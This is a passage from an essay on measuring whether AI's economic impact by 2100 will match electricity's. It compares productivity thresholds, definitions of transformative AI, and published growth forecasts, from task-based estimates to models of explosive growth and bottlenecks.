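The railroads' own rates spread the effect over the 60 years from 1830, when the first American lines opened, to 1890.

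Most of the thresholds for matching a total are small. American TFP grew by 0.79% a year between 1974 and 2012. At that pace, AI would need to supply only about an eighth of TFP growth to reach 0.10 points. Measuring AI over a longer period than electricity cuts the required annual rate by more than half, and counting electricity's contribution only until 1940 lowers the threshold further. If electricity had kept adding 0.20 points a year until 1970, its total on Crafts and Woltjer's figures would be about 14% instead of 8%.

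Even if AI had added nothing by the end of 2026, it could still reach 9.2% by adding 0.12 points a year over the remaining 74 years.

A harder problem is that historians keep revising the estimates. The figure for electricity in the 1920s went from 0.98 points in 2001 to 0.23 in 2017 and 0.37 in 2021, partly because the studies counted different things. For example, Crafts and Woltjer attribute only 0.07 points of their 0.37 to capital deepening, whereas Crafts attributed 0.23 points to it in 2001. Economists in 2100 will presumably have a different estimate, so anyone betting on the outcome would do better to specify a fixed threshold, such as 9%, than "electricity's contribution".

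AI's contribution will be difficult to measure too, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by Coyle and Poquiz showing that the statistics miss free digital products and improvements in personalised services. Crafts (2010) illustrates how large such omissions can be. A conventional calculation valued the internet at $50 per American in 2005, but Goolsbee and Klenow arrived at $2,500 by including the value of people's time. Time savings also accounted for about half the benefit of British railways in 1912. Electricity's measured contribution leaves out gains of the same kind, so it is unclear which technology's impact is understated more.

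The profits of AI companies are a poor measure of AI's economic impact, because most of the gains from a new technology can go to others. Crafts cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that users received 98% of the gains from new technology in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate in *Railroads and Manufacturing* that railroad capital earned society a 45% return, ten times what its owners earned.

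### Matching the yearly rate

If AI must match electricity's yearly rate instead of its total, the threshold rises from 0.10 points to 0.23. On Crafts's older estimate, it rises from 0.19 to 0.56. Using only electricity's best decade raises it to as much as 0.98.

The same future can pass one of these versions and fail another. If AI adds 0.15 points a year throughout the 90 years, its total is 13.5%, well above 9.2%, but it never reaches 0.23 points in any year. If it instead adds 1 point a year for one decade and nothing before or after, its total of 10% passes, and its best decade exceeds even the highest estimate for electricity. However, its average over the 90 years is only 0.11 points, which fails.

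Comparing the best decade of each technology is arguably the fairest of these, since the periods are the same length. It is also closer to what people usually mean by a transformation. Hardly anyone would notice an extra 0.10 points of growth a year, even though it would leave the country about 10% richer after 90 years. A peak threshold could also be met well before 2100, since a strong decade in the 2030s would settle the question.

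Its weakness is that the result depends on where the decade starts and ends. Firms keep idle workers and machines during a slump, so measured productivity falls, then recovers when they use them again. Bakker and colleagues cite research by Robert Inklaar and others finding that this was the main reason measured TFP in American manufacturing fell between 1929 and 1933. A decade that began in a slump and ended in a boom would therefore exaggerate the contribution of whatever technology was spreading at the time. The risk is greater over shorter periods. Crafts's estimate for computing was 1.86 points a year for 1996–2000, while Crafts and Woltjer give 1.50 for 1995–2004.

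### A break in the trend of GDP per person

A lasting change in the growth of GDP per person is an attractive definition because governments publish the figures and no one has to isolate AI's share to see whether growth has changed. But electricity itself would probably not meet it. Crafts and Woltjer reproduce these figures for growth in American output per hour, the main source of growth in GDP per person:

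| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1913 | 1.62 |
| 1913–50 | 3.30 |
| 1950–74 | 2.71 |
| 1974–90 | 1.31 |

Growth doubled after 1913, an increase of 1.68 percentage points. On Crafts and Woltjer's figures, electricity's contribution rose by at most 0.27 points, from 0.10 before 1919 to 0.37 in the 1920s, which is about a sixth of the increase. The rest came from schooling, mass production, chemicals, cars and many less famous improvements. A definition that required AI to cause an increase as large as the one after 1913 would therefore set a threshold several times higher than electricity's contribution.

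An effect of electricity's true size would also be almost impossible to detect in the growth figures. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and each year is independent of the last. Comparing two 20-year averages could then reliably detect a change of about 1.3 points, but detecting a change of 0.23 points would take roughly 600 years of data before the change and another 600 after it.

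The dates also matter, because the years from 1913 to 1950 include the Depression and both world wars. The faster growth lasted about 60 years, and whether that counts as "lasting" depends on how long the observer waits. An economist in 2100 would have only 30 years of evidence about a break that began in 2070.

Some definitions use the level of GDP instead. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, does this, and its most extreme scenario has GDP 32% higher by 2030. That increase would exceed every total for electricity in the first table, even after subtracting several years of ordinary growth. Levels are easier to observe than trends over a short period, but over 90 years, small differences in the trend assumed for a world without AI compound into large ones.

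### Fewer people in work

Garfinkel suggested labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, as a possible measure of a transformation much larger than electricity's. He thought there was a good chance it would eventually fall to nearly zero. Statistical agencies measure it regularly, and a fall that large would be unmistakable by the end.

The decline might not look like a break, however. If participation fell from 60% to nearly zero over 70 years, it would fall by less than 1 percentage point a year on average, and much of the early decline could be mistaken for the effect of an ageing population. Garfinkel himself noted that the decline could be very drawn out.

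It is also hard to tell from participation alone whether AI is the cause, because people also stop working when they are old, studying, or rich enough not to need a wage. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) recommends tracking wages alongside the number of jobs, which would help separate these causes. Pay would tend to fall with participation if employers needed fewer people because of AI, but employers would have to pay more to keep people who were leaving because they were better off.

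The most serious objection to this definition is that it fits electricity and railroads poorly, since they changed the work people did but left most of them employed. AI could fail the test despite raising output by 30%, if everyone kept working, and could pass by replacing workers at only slightly lower cost, which would add little to productivity. Participation is useful for recognising a world in which AI does most of the work, but it is a poor measure of whether AI's effect is as large as electricity's.

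### Asking people to judge

Informed judges can consider benefits that productivity figures leave out, such as electric light, shorter journeys and time freed from housework. They can also rate a technology at any time, as they do on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at level 8. But their ratings depend on who they are, what they have read and how recently the technology appeared.

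Experts can revise such judgements long after the events. Fogel overturned the view that the railroads were indispensable, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg have since reopened the question.

Popular judgement and growth accounting can also rank technologies differently. Crafts and Woltjer's figures for computing and communications, added up in the same way as those for electricity, total about 35% between 1974 and 2012, more than four times electricity's 8%. Their figures for steam total about 25%, but over 150 years. Few people would say that computers have already mattered four times as much as electricity. Either the public undervalues computing or, more plausibly, growth accounting misses much of what people value in electricity. If the second explanation is right, AI could pass a productivity threshold long before most people considered it as important as electricity.

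Baumann's alternative is to ask whether people would call AI the most important thing that happened this century. This avoids economic statistics, but it compares AI with everything else that happens, including wars, pandemics and climate change. The same impact from AI might rank first in a quiet century and third in an eventful one. Even electricity might not meet this definition for the twentieth century, which also had two world wars and nuclear weapons.

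This definition also counts harm. If AI caused a catastrophe, people might well call it the most important event of the century, even though AI would have lowered productivity. Someone who expects either great benefits or great damage from AI should therefore give a higher probability under this definition than under any measure of output.

### Why the industrial revolution is an awkward threshold

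Baumann had also asked about AI "at least as transformative as the industrial revolution", a higher threshold that is hard to quantify. Garfinkel pointed to a growth textbook in which the economist David Weil notes that growth during the industrial revolution was not particularly fast and did not slow down when the period ended. Weil attributes this to the new technologies being confined to a few industries at first, and argues that the revolution mattered mainly as the beginning of continual growth.

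Recent estimates by Crafts and Woltjer show British output per hour growing by 0.2% a year in 1760–1800, 0.3% in 1800–30 and 1.1% in 1830–60. Older research put growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 1.45% a year in 1800–30, well above the current estimate of 0.37%, because it gave too much weight to the booming cotton industry and used an unsuitable price index. The industries that modernised produced only 29% of output between 1780 and 1860 but accounted for 65% of TFP growth. Other large sectors, such as domestic service, hardly changed.

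The industrial revolution is a lower threshold than the age of electricity when measured by the speed of progress at the time. British total factor productivity grew by about 0.5% a year in 1780–1860, compared with 1.3% in the United States in 1899–1941. Garfinkel thought the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries probably brought greater technological changes in concrete terms.

The change in the growth trend set the industrial revolution apart. British output per hour went from growing by 0.2% a year to 1.1%, which cut its doubling time from about 350 years to 63. There are two ways to translate that change into a threshold for AI, and the history doesn't show which is right. Adding the same 0.9 points would take a country growing by 1.5% a year to 2.4%, while multiplying its growth by the same factor, more than five, would take it to over 8%. Some forecasters use a much higher threshold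 of 30% a year.

Crafts argued that the essence of the industrial revolution was "the ‘invention of a new method of invention’", which sped up technological progress in the long run. He thought AI might do something similar by making research more productive. If so, much of its importance could appear after 2100. Steam power's importance would have been hard to judge in 1800, since by one estimate British national income that year would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. Similarly, Garfinkel said that even with a recording of the future, he might have trouble identifying the decade in which AI had caused a transformation of this size.

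### Definitions of transformative AI

The usual meaning of "transformative AI" among people who study its risks comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In his short definition, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

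- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which people then widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

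The detailed version is easier to apply, but its condition about jobs concerns what AI *can* do, not what it has done to the economy. AI could meet that condition years before firms reorganised around the technology, or while laws and customs kept people in their jobs. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. He put the chance of meeting the detailed one within 20 years at 10% or more. The chance of an electricity-sized effect on productivity by 2036 could be lower, because the ability may arrive before the effect.

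In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the short definition underestimated the change it described. They often took it to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. He compared six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution far exceeded any other, including the change that came with electricity. He added that the organisation was thinking of the date by which such an impact would be more or less locked in, which could be well before anyone felt it in full.

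Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone separated the sizes of change that the single word had covered. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* sets out three levels:

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
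| Radically transformative | Measures of human progress and well-being, to an extreme degree | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

On this scale, Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is radically transformative, one level above an electricity-sized impact. Garfinkel later made a similar distinction between a general-purpose technology and a "revolutionary technology".

All three levels require change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Electricity qualifies easily, since removing it today would probably cause enormous loss of life. That loss would not measure electricity's counterfactual contribution, because a society that has built its hospitals, water supply and trade around electricity would suffer far more without it than a society that had never had it and had built around something else. By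 2100 people might likewise depend on AI for nearly everything, even if the alternatives would have left them only slightly poorer.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave no figure for the rise in productivity. Other researchers have proposed figures, but for much larger changes than the one electricity caused. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, required AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work, while noting that researchers had not agreed on a threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the work being measured changes over time. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, but people moved to other tasks, so their share of current work stayed high. Karnofsky avoided this problem by using the tasks as they were in 2016.

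Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal have since defined transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. American TFP growth averaged 0.79% a year from 1974 to 2012, so it would have to reach about 2.4% to 4%. AI would have to add 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, or 7 to 14 times what Bakker and colleagues found that electricity added in the 1920s. A forecaster could therefore doubt that AI will be "transformative" in this sense and still be nearly certain that it will match electricity.

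### Dividing the credit

AI runs on computers, and computers run on electricity. Suppose an accounting firm saves $100 a day by using an AI system. The saving would disappear without AI, without computers, or without electricity. If we measure each technology's contribution by what would be lost without it, each contributes the full $100, and the three contributions add up to $300. When a benefit depends on several technologies together, their counterfactual contributions add up to more than the total, so a large contribution from AI does not imply a smaller one from computing.

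Garfinkel counted only what electricity contributed from 1900 to 1940, before modern computers existed, so AI's achievements can't raise the threshold AI has to meet. AI's dependence on electricity matters much more to judges asked to rank the two technologies over all of history, because they could reasonably give electricity part of the credit for AI.

Computing is a bigger difficulty, because the line between AI and other software may disappear. Crafts's estimates for computing depend heavily on where such lines are drawn. Leaving out software and communications equipment cuts them from 0.69 points a year to 0.46 for 1974–90, and from 1.86 to 1.15 for 1996–2000. If people in 2100 call nearly all software AI, economists might credit AI with everything that computing adds. Even at the 0.64 points a year of 2004–12, this relabelling alone would take AI past every threshold for matching a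 total in the first table. The baseline therefore has to be a world with computers and conventional software but no AI.

Growth accounting avoids counting the same gain twice because its parts add up to total growth. But it would credit the accounting firm's saving to the accounting industry unless someone estimated AI's spillovers, as historians had to do for electric motors. The share credited to Gordon's great inventions depended heavily on which industries were counted, and AI will raise the same problem in almost every service industry.

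Other inventions will share the credit for AI's impact. If AI systems design a new crop that doubles yields, growth accounting will record most of the gain in farming and seed production. Karnofsky's definition could credit AI even if everyone credited biotechnology, provided the AI systems could have done all the scientists' work themselves. A counterfactual comparison would give AI partial credit, depending on how soon human scientists would have developed the crop anyway. If AI brought it forward by ten years, AI would get credit for only those ten years of better harvests.

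The same reasoning applies to whatever people would have built in place of AI. In an earlier version of their railroad study, Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that productivity would have been 25% lower without railroads, and still 22% lower if the country had dug the canals engineers had proposed. They could calculate the second figure because the canal routes were known, but no such plans exist for the software people would have written instead of AI.

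## What economic models predict

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points a year. The threshold for matching electricity, based on Bakker and colleagues' estimate, is 0.23 points of TFP growth a year, or 9.2% over 40 years. The low forecasts mostly treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper, while the very high ones assume that it can replace people at nearly everything, including research.

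### Adding up the savings, task by task

The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and several of the other cautious ones borrow his method. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and estimates how many of them AI will make cheaper, and by how much. He relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, by which a 20% saving on a task that makes up 1% of all costs in the economy raises TFP by about 0.2%. Adding up all such savings gives

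TFP gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

Each of the two terms is itself a product. The share of affected tasks is the share that AI could do or speed up (the "exposed" tasks) times the fraction of those where using AI would pay. Acemoglu took 19.9% for the first from a 2023 study that rated occupational tasks against the abilities of language models. For the second he used 23%, from research on computer vision, which found that American firms would save money by using AI in only that fraction of the tasks it could do. The cost saving is the saving in labour times labour's share of the cost. He put the labour saving at 27%, the average of a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain among customer service staff, and labour's share at 57%. So

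- affected tasks: 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of output;
- average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%;
- TFP gain: 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.71% over ten years.

That figure is from Acemoglu's 2024 draft, and he lowered it to 0.66% in the published version. Both are about 0.07 percentage points a year. He regarded even this as an upper limit because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. When he allowed for harder tasks, where the right decision depends more on context, his estimate fell below 0.53%.

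Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and raised three of its four inputs. They raised exposure to 60%, which alone triples the result, using a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. They raised the fraction worth automating to 50%, because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper a year, which will make more uses of AI profitable. They raised the labour saving to 40% by including an experiment Acemoglu had left out, in which programmers worked 56% faster. The result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times the original figure.

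Aghion and Bunel make a strong case for the second change, since holding the 23% constant means assuming that AI will get no cheaper in a decade. The other two changes are less consistent with each other. A broad count of exposed tasks includes work where AI helps only a little, so it should be paired with a smaller average saving, but they paired it with a larger one from experiments on work that suits AI unusually well. They also gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending only on which published studies supply the inputs.

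An estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, lies between the two. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same task ratings as Acemoglu but found an exposure of 40%. The ratings sort tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work, while Arnon also counted those where it could do between 50% and 90%.

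Arnon then spread the gains over time, based on how quickly workplaces adopted computers, the internet and cloud services. AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then falls as firms run out of new places to use it. AI raises the level of TFP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Its contribution to annual growth eventually settles at a little under 0.04 points, because the industries that use AI most were already improving faster than the rest and come to make up more of the economy.

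| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 40% |
| Fraction of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 23% at first |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

*Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD working paper, includes links between industries and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The links raise the total because cheaper legal or software services lower costs for the firms that buy them. But industries that AI barely improves tend to take up a growing share of spending, which reduces the total.

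A 2025 update by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, shows another reason the OECD's numbers are higher than Acemoglu's. They assumed an average gain of 30% and applied it to all the inputs to a task, reasoning that a person who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. Acemoglu applied his 27% gain to labour alone, which reduced it to about 15%. The update projects 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year of labour productivity growth for the United States and Britain. The low end assumes that firms adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, and the high end as fast as they adopted mobile phones.

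### How far these gains go towards electricity's

The table below compares the four TFP estimates with electricity. The last column extends each rate beyond its forecast period, so it shows only what would happen if the same pace continued.

| Estimate | Points of TFP a year | Total after ten years | Time to reach 9.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% | More than 130 years |
| Arnon | 0.15 on average | 1.5% | Not by 2100, because the gains fade |
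| OECD (*Miracle or Myth?*) | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% | 15–37 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 6.8% | 14 years |
| Electricity in the 1920s | 0.23 | 2.3% | 40 years |

If the test is to match the yearly rate of electricity's best decade, the OECD's whole range passes, though only just at the low end. Arnon's peak of 0.2 points falls slightly short, and Acemoglu's rate is less than a third of what is needed. The update's range for labour productivity in the United States also passes narrowly at the low end, starting at 0.4 points compared with the 0.37 that Crafts and Woltjer credited to electricity in the 1920s.

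None of the central estimates reaches electricity's total within ten years, but a forecast for 2100 covers another six decades. Only Arnon gives a detailed projection for those later decades, with a gain of 3.7% by 2075. Extending it to 2100 at 0.04 percentage points a year gives about 4.7%. That would exceed the gain of about 2.8% implied by Fogel's estimate for the railroads, but it is only about half of electricity's 9.2%.

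The more serious limit is that these estimates hold AI's abilities roughly constant. The ratings of exposed tasks are based on what language models could do in 2023, in some versions with added software, and most of the savings were measured with tools from 2022 and 2023. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Arnon allows for larger savings per task as the technology improves, and the OECD's higher scenarios allow for better software, but no one in this group assumes that AI will learn to do most of the work it could not do in 2023. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe shortened the horizon to five years because, as Cunningham reports, the method does not capture long-term transformation.

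The formula also gives the share of the economy that AI would have to affect to produce an electricity-sized gain of 9.2% by 2100. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 15.4%, that share is 60% (0.60 × 0.154 = 0.092). If AI did its tasks with almost no human labour, the saving would be 57% and the share would fall to 16%. Hulten's theorem is only approximate for changes that large. Even so, AI could produce an electricity-sized gain without doing most jobs.

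### Forecasts by analogy

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast based on earlier technologies. They estimated that if AI has an effect similar to that of electricity or computers, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, well above most of the task-based estimates. The higher figure comes from Europe, where growth rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, when electricity was spreading through factories. The lower figure comes from the United States, where growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, during the spread of computing.

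The European figure of 1.3 points is more than five times the 0.23 points that Bakker and colleagues found for the United States, partly because 0.23 refers to TFP and 1.3 to labour productivity. But it is still more than three times Crafts and Woltjer's 0.37 points for American labour productivity.

The main reason is that the subtraction counts everything that changed between the two periods as an effect of electricity. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914–20 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but Europe was still recovering after 1920. Cars, chemicals and American production methods were also spreading. The same subtraction for the United States gives 1.68 points, of which electricity explains only about a sixth. If that share held for Europe, electricity would explain about 0.2 of the 1.3 points. Electrification may have mattered more in Europe than in America, but the subtraction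 can't show whether it did.

For computing, by contrast, the method underestimates the effect. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computing and communications added 1.50 points a year in 1995–2004, almost twice the 0.8 points in the analogy. Computers were already adding to growth before 1995, so subtracting the earlier period's growth removes part of their effect.

Even with better historical numbers, an analogy with electricity could not settle whether AI will matter as much, because the analogy assumes that it will. The bank Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI would raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for a decade, which it noted was roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, then assumed 1.5 points in its 2024 model, partly because of the Goldman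 Sachs forecast, as Cunningham's summaries show. Several similar numbers in the literature are therefore not independent evidence.

### Gains that fade and gains that continue

Nearly all the gains in the estimates so far are level effects. Whether AI's gains will actually take that form depends on what kind of invention it is. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds and give a historical example of each.

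The light bulb had only a level effect, which ended once every workplace had electric light. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, was a general-purpose technology, and each invention it led to brought a temporary gain. When many of these gains overlap, they can look like a lasting one for decades. The compound microscope made research more productive by helping scientists make discoveries unrelated to lenses.

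Baily and colleagues classify generative AI with both the dynamo and the microscope, based partly on patents and on what company managers tell investors. This classification doesn't measure how large AI's effect will be. They add that generative AI may matter no more than the earlier advances in computing that already contribute to today's growth rate. In that case it would keep growth from falling but not raise it, which would satisfy Garfinkel's economist but not Baumann's test.

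A 2023 calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek shows how much the difference between a one-time gain and lasting faster growth matters over a long period. They assumed that AI makes people who work with information 30% more productive and that such work makes up 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% over ten years. That is about twice electricity's total. In another scenario, they added a lasting increase of 1 percentage point in annual growth from faster innovation. From 2026 to 2100, that extra point would more than double output on top of the 18% gain (1.01 to the power of 74 is 2.09).

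### What happens when AI does research

Economists who study long-run growth usually trace it to ideas. Two bakeries can't use the same oven at once, but any number of them can use the same recipe, so one discovery can raise productivity everywhere. Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard equation that combines these two facts:

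growth rate of *A* = constant × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^φ.

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured as TFP, and *I* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from increasing research effort at a given time, and φ measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. In the long run, technology rises in proportion to *I*^(λ/φ). A study by Nicholas Bloom and others implies that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States. Permanently doubling research effort would therefore eventually raise TFP by about 25%, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25.

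This somewhat weakens the claim that an invention like the microscope raises growth forever. If AI doubled the effective amount of research once and then stopped improving, the economy would approach a level 25% higher and growth would return to its old rate. In this model, growth stays faster only if research effort keeps growing faster. A 25% gain is still nearly three times electricity's total, so a single doubling would be enough for the question about 2100 if most of the gain arrived by then.

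Growth can speed up by itself only if higher output increases the inputs that produce growth. In today's economy, higher output buys more machines but not more people, and people do most of the work and the research. If AI could take their place, higher output would also add AI workers and researchers. The calculation below shows what happens to output when society doubles everything that investment can produce, using 0.32 for research and a 30% share of income for capital.

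| What machines and AI can do | Output after doubling everything that investment can produce |
|---|---|
| People still do the ordinary work and the research | × 1.23 (2^0.30) |
| AI does the research, people do the ordinary work | × 1.54 (2^0.62) |
| AI does both | × 2.50 (2^1.32) |

When the multiple is below 2, each round of investment yields less than the one before, and growth eventually stops accelerating. When it is above 2, each round yields more than the one before, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. In the equation, output then becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity, though in reality some resource would run short first.

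*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature, finds that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research. The middle row helps explain this result. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. Their main argument is based on the feedback between output and research, and it doesn't require every input to double fully. With returns to research of 0.32, growth accelerates if doubling machines and AI workers multiplies output by at least 1.6.

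They also argue that growth could be explosive even without new technology, because AI workers might be cheap to make. By one common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 prices, hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 per worker. In their model, output then grows by more than 30% a year if society invests at least 20% of its income, a normal rate for rich countries.

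However, the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000, and society would have to invest its entire income to reach 30%. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. In addition, more workers may only produce more of the same goods, an objection Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept. People who already own a good car and a warm house gain less from a second of each than from something new, so growth in income per person would be harder to sustain without better technology.

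Erdil and Besiroglu judged the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 to be about even. Because this estimate requires both to happen, the chance of explosive growth once AI can replace workers must be at least as high. Anyone who accepts the estimate must also put the chance that AI matches electricity in importance at about 50% or more, since it could do so without explosive growth. The estimate is a judgement rather than an output of the equations, and they warned against trusting it too much because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

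Their replies to the objections vary in strength. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would be giving up enormous wealth and possibly military power. They noted that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of some machinery between the 1780s and the 1840s, yet smugglers got both out. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals, but it is less relevant if the major powers agree to restrict AI. Another objection is that AI might take over tasks very slowly. They considered 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay between the first visible effects on the economy and full automation, which still fits within the century.

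Ege Erdil, one of the two, has been more cautious about the near term. In 2025, he and others at Epoch AI published GATE, a model in which the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Cunningham records that Erdil said he did not personally expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

The main argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many different tasks done, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a restaurant meal takes ten minutes of staff time, one for taking the order and nine for cooking and serving. If a machine takes the orders instead, the same staff can serve about 11% more meals. Making the machine a thousand times faster wouldn't increase that further, because each meal would still need nine minutes of staff time.

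Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. They modelled AI as the latest stage of automation and found that growth could become explosive if machines did every task in production and research. If some essential tasks remained hard to improve, growth could stay limited even if nearly everything else were automated. Research can be limited in the same way. Aghion and Bunel mention that AI has proposed millions of possible new materials, but laboratories still have to make and test them. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

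A bottleneck limits the size of a gain, but the limit can be high. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the case where machines supply some tasks in practically unlimited amounts and the economy moves its other resources to the rest. If *f* is the share of tasks that machines can't do cheaply, then

output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero in the restaurant, where every meal needs fixed amounts of each task. Published estimates for capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87. With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold. With a quarter left to people and σ at one third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, it rises eightfold. An eightfold rise is growth of about 30% a year if it takes eight years, or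 about 4% a year if it takes 50.

The formula also applies to the electricity threshold. If machines made a tenth of all tasks practically free, output would rise by 11% with σ at zero and by 23% with σ at 0.5, both more than electricity's 9.2%. "Practically free" is a demanding condition, but the example shows that bottlenecks are a much better argument against growth of 30% a year than against an effect the size of electricity's.

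In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (March 2026 version), Jones and Tonetti used seventy years of American data to estimate that machines improve faster than people by 3 percentage points a year or more. A firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. They calculated that if automation had stopped at its 1950 level, essentially all American TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If this is right, a forecast covering only the first ten years of AI will miss most of its effect.

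They then simulated a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In the January 2026 version, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and reaches 5% a year or more in every scenario, but the increase is slow. Output per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. That means an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year until 2040 and almost 0.7 in the two decades after.

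The 19% gain by 2060 is twice electricity's total, with 40 years of the century left, although economists often cite this result as pessimistic. The comparison is inexact because the simulation covers all automation, so some of the gain would come from machines unrelated to AI. But the 19% is measured against constant growth, so it would understate AI's contribution if growth would otherwise have slowed.

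In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether machines ever take over the last tasks makes little difference before 2100. They modeled one future in which machines eventually do everything and output becomes infinite, and another in which a few tasks always need people and growth eventually falls back to the slow pace of human improvement. The two paths look almost the same for the first 75 years. The weakest part of the work is the data on how many tasks machines have already taken over, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT. They warned that better data could change the results.

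Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in less technical terms in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only when machines do the great majority of such tasks, which delays the large gains. In an earlier summary of the paper, he wrote that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post about the published version, he expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

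### How quickly machines take over the remaining tasks

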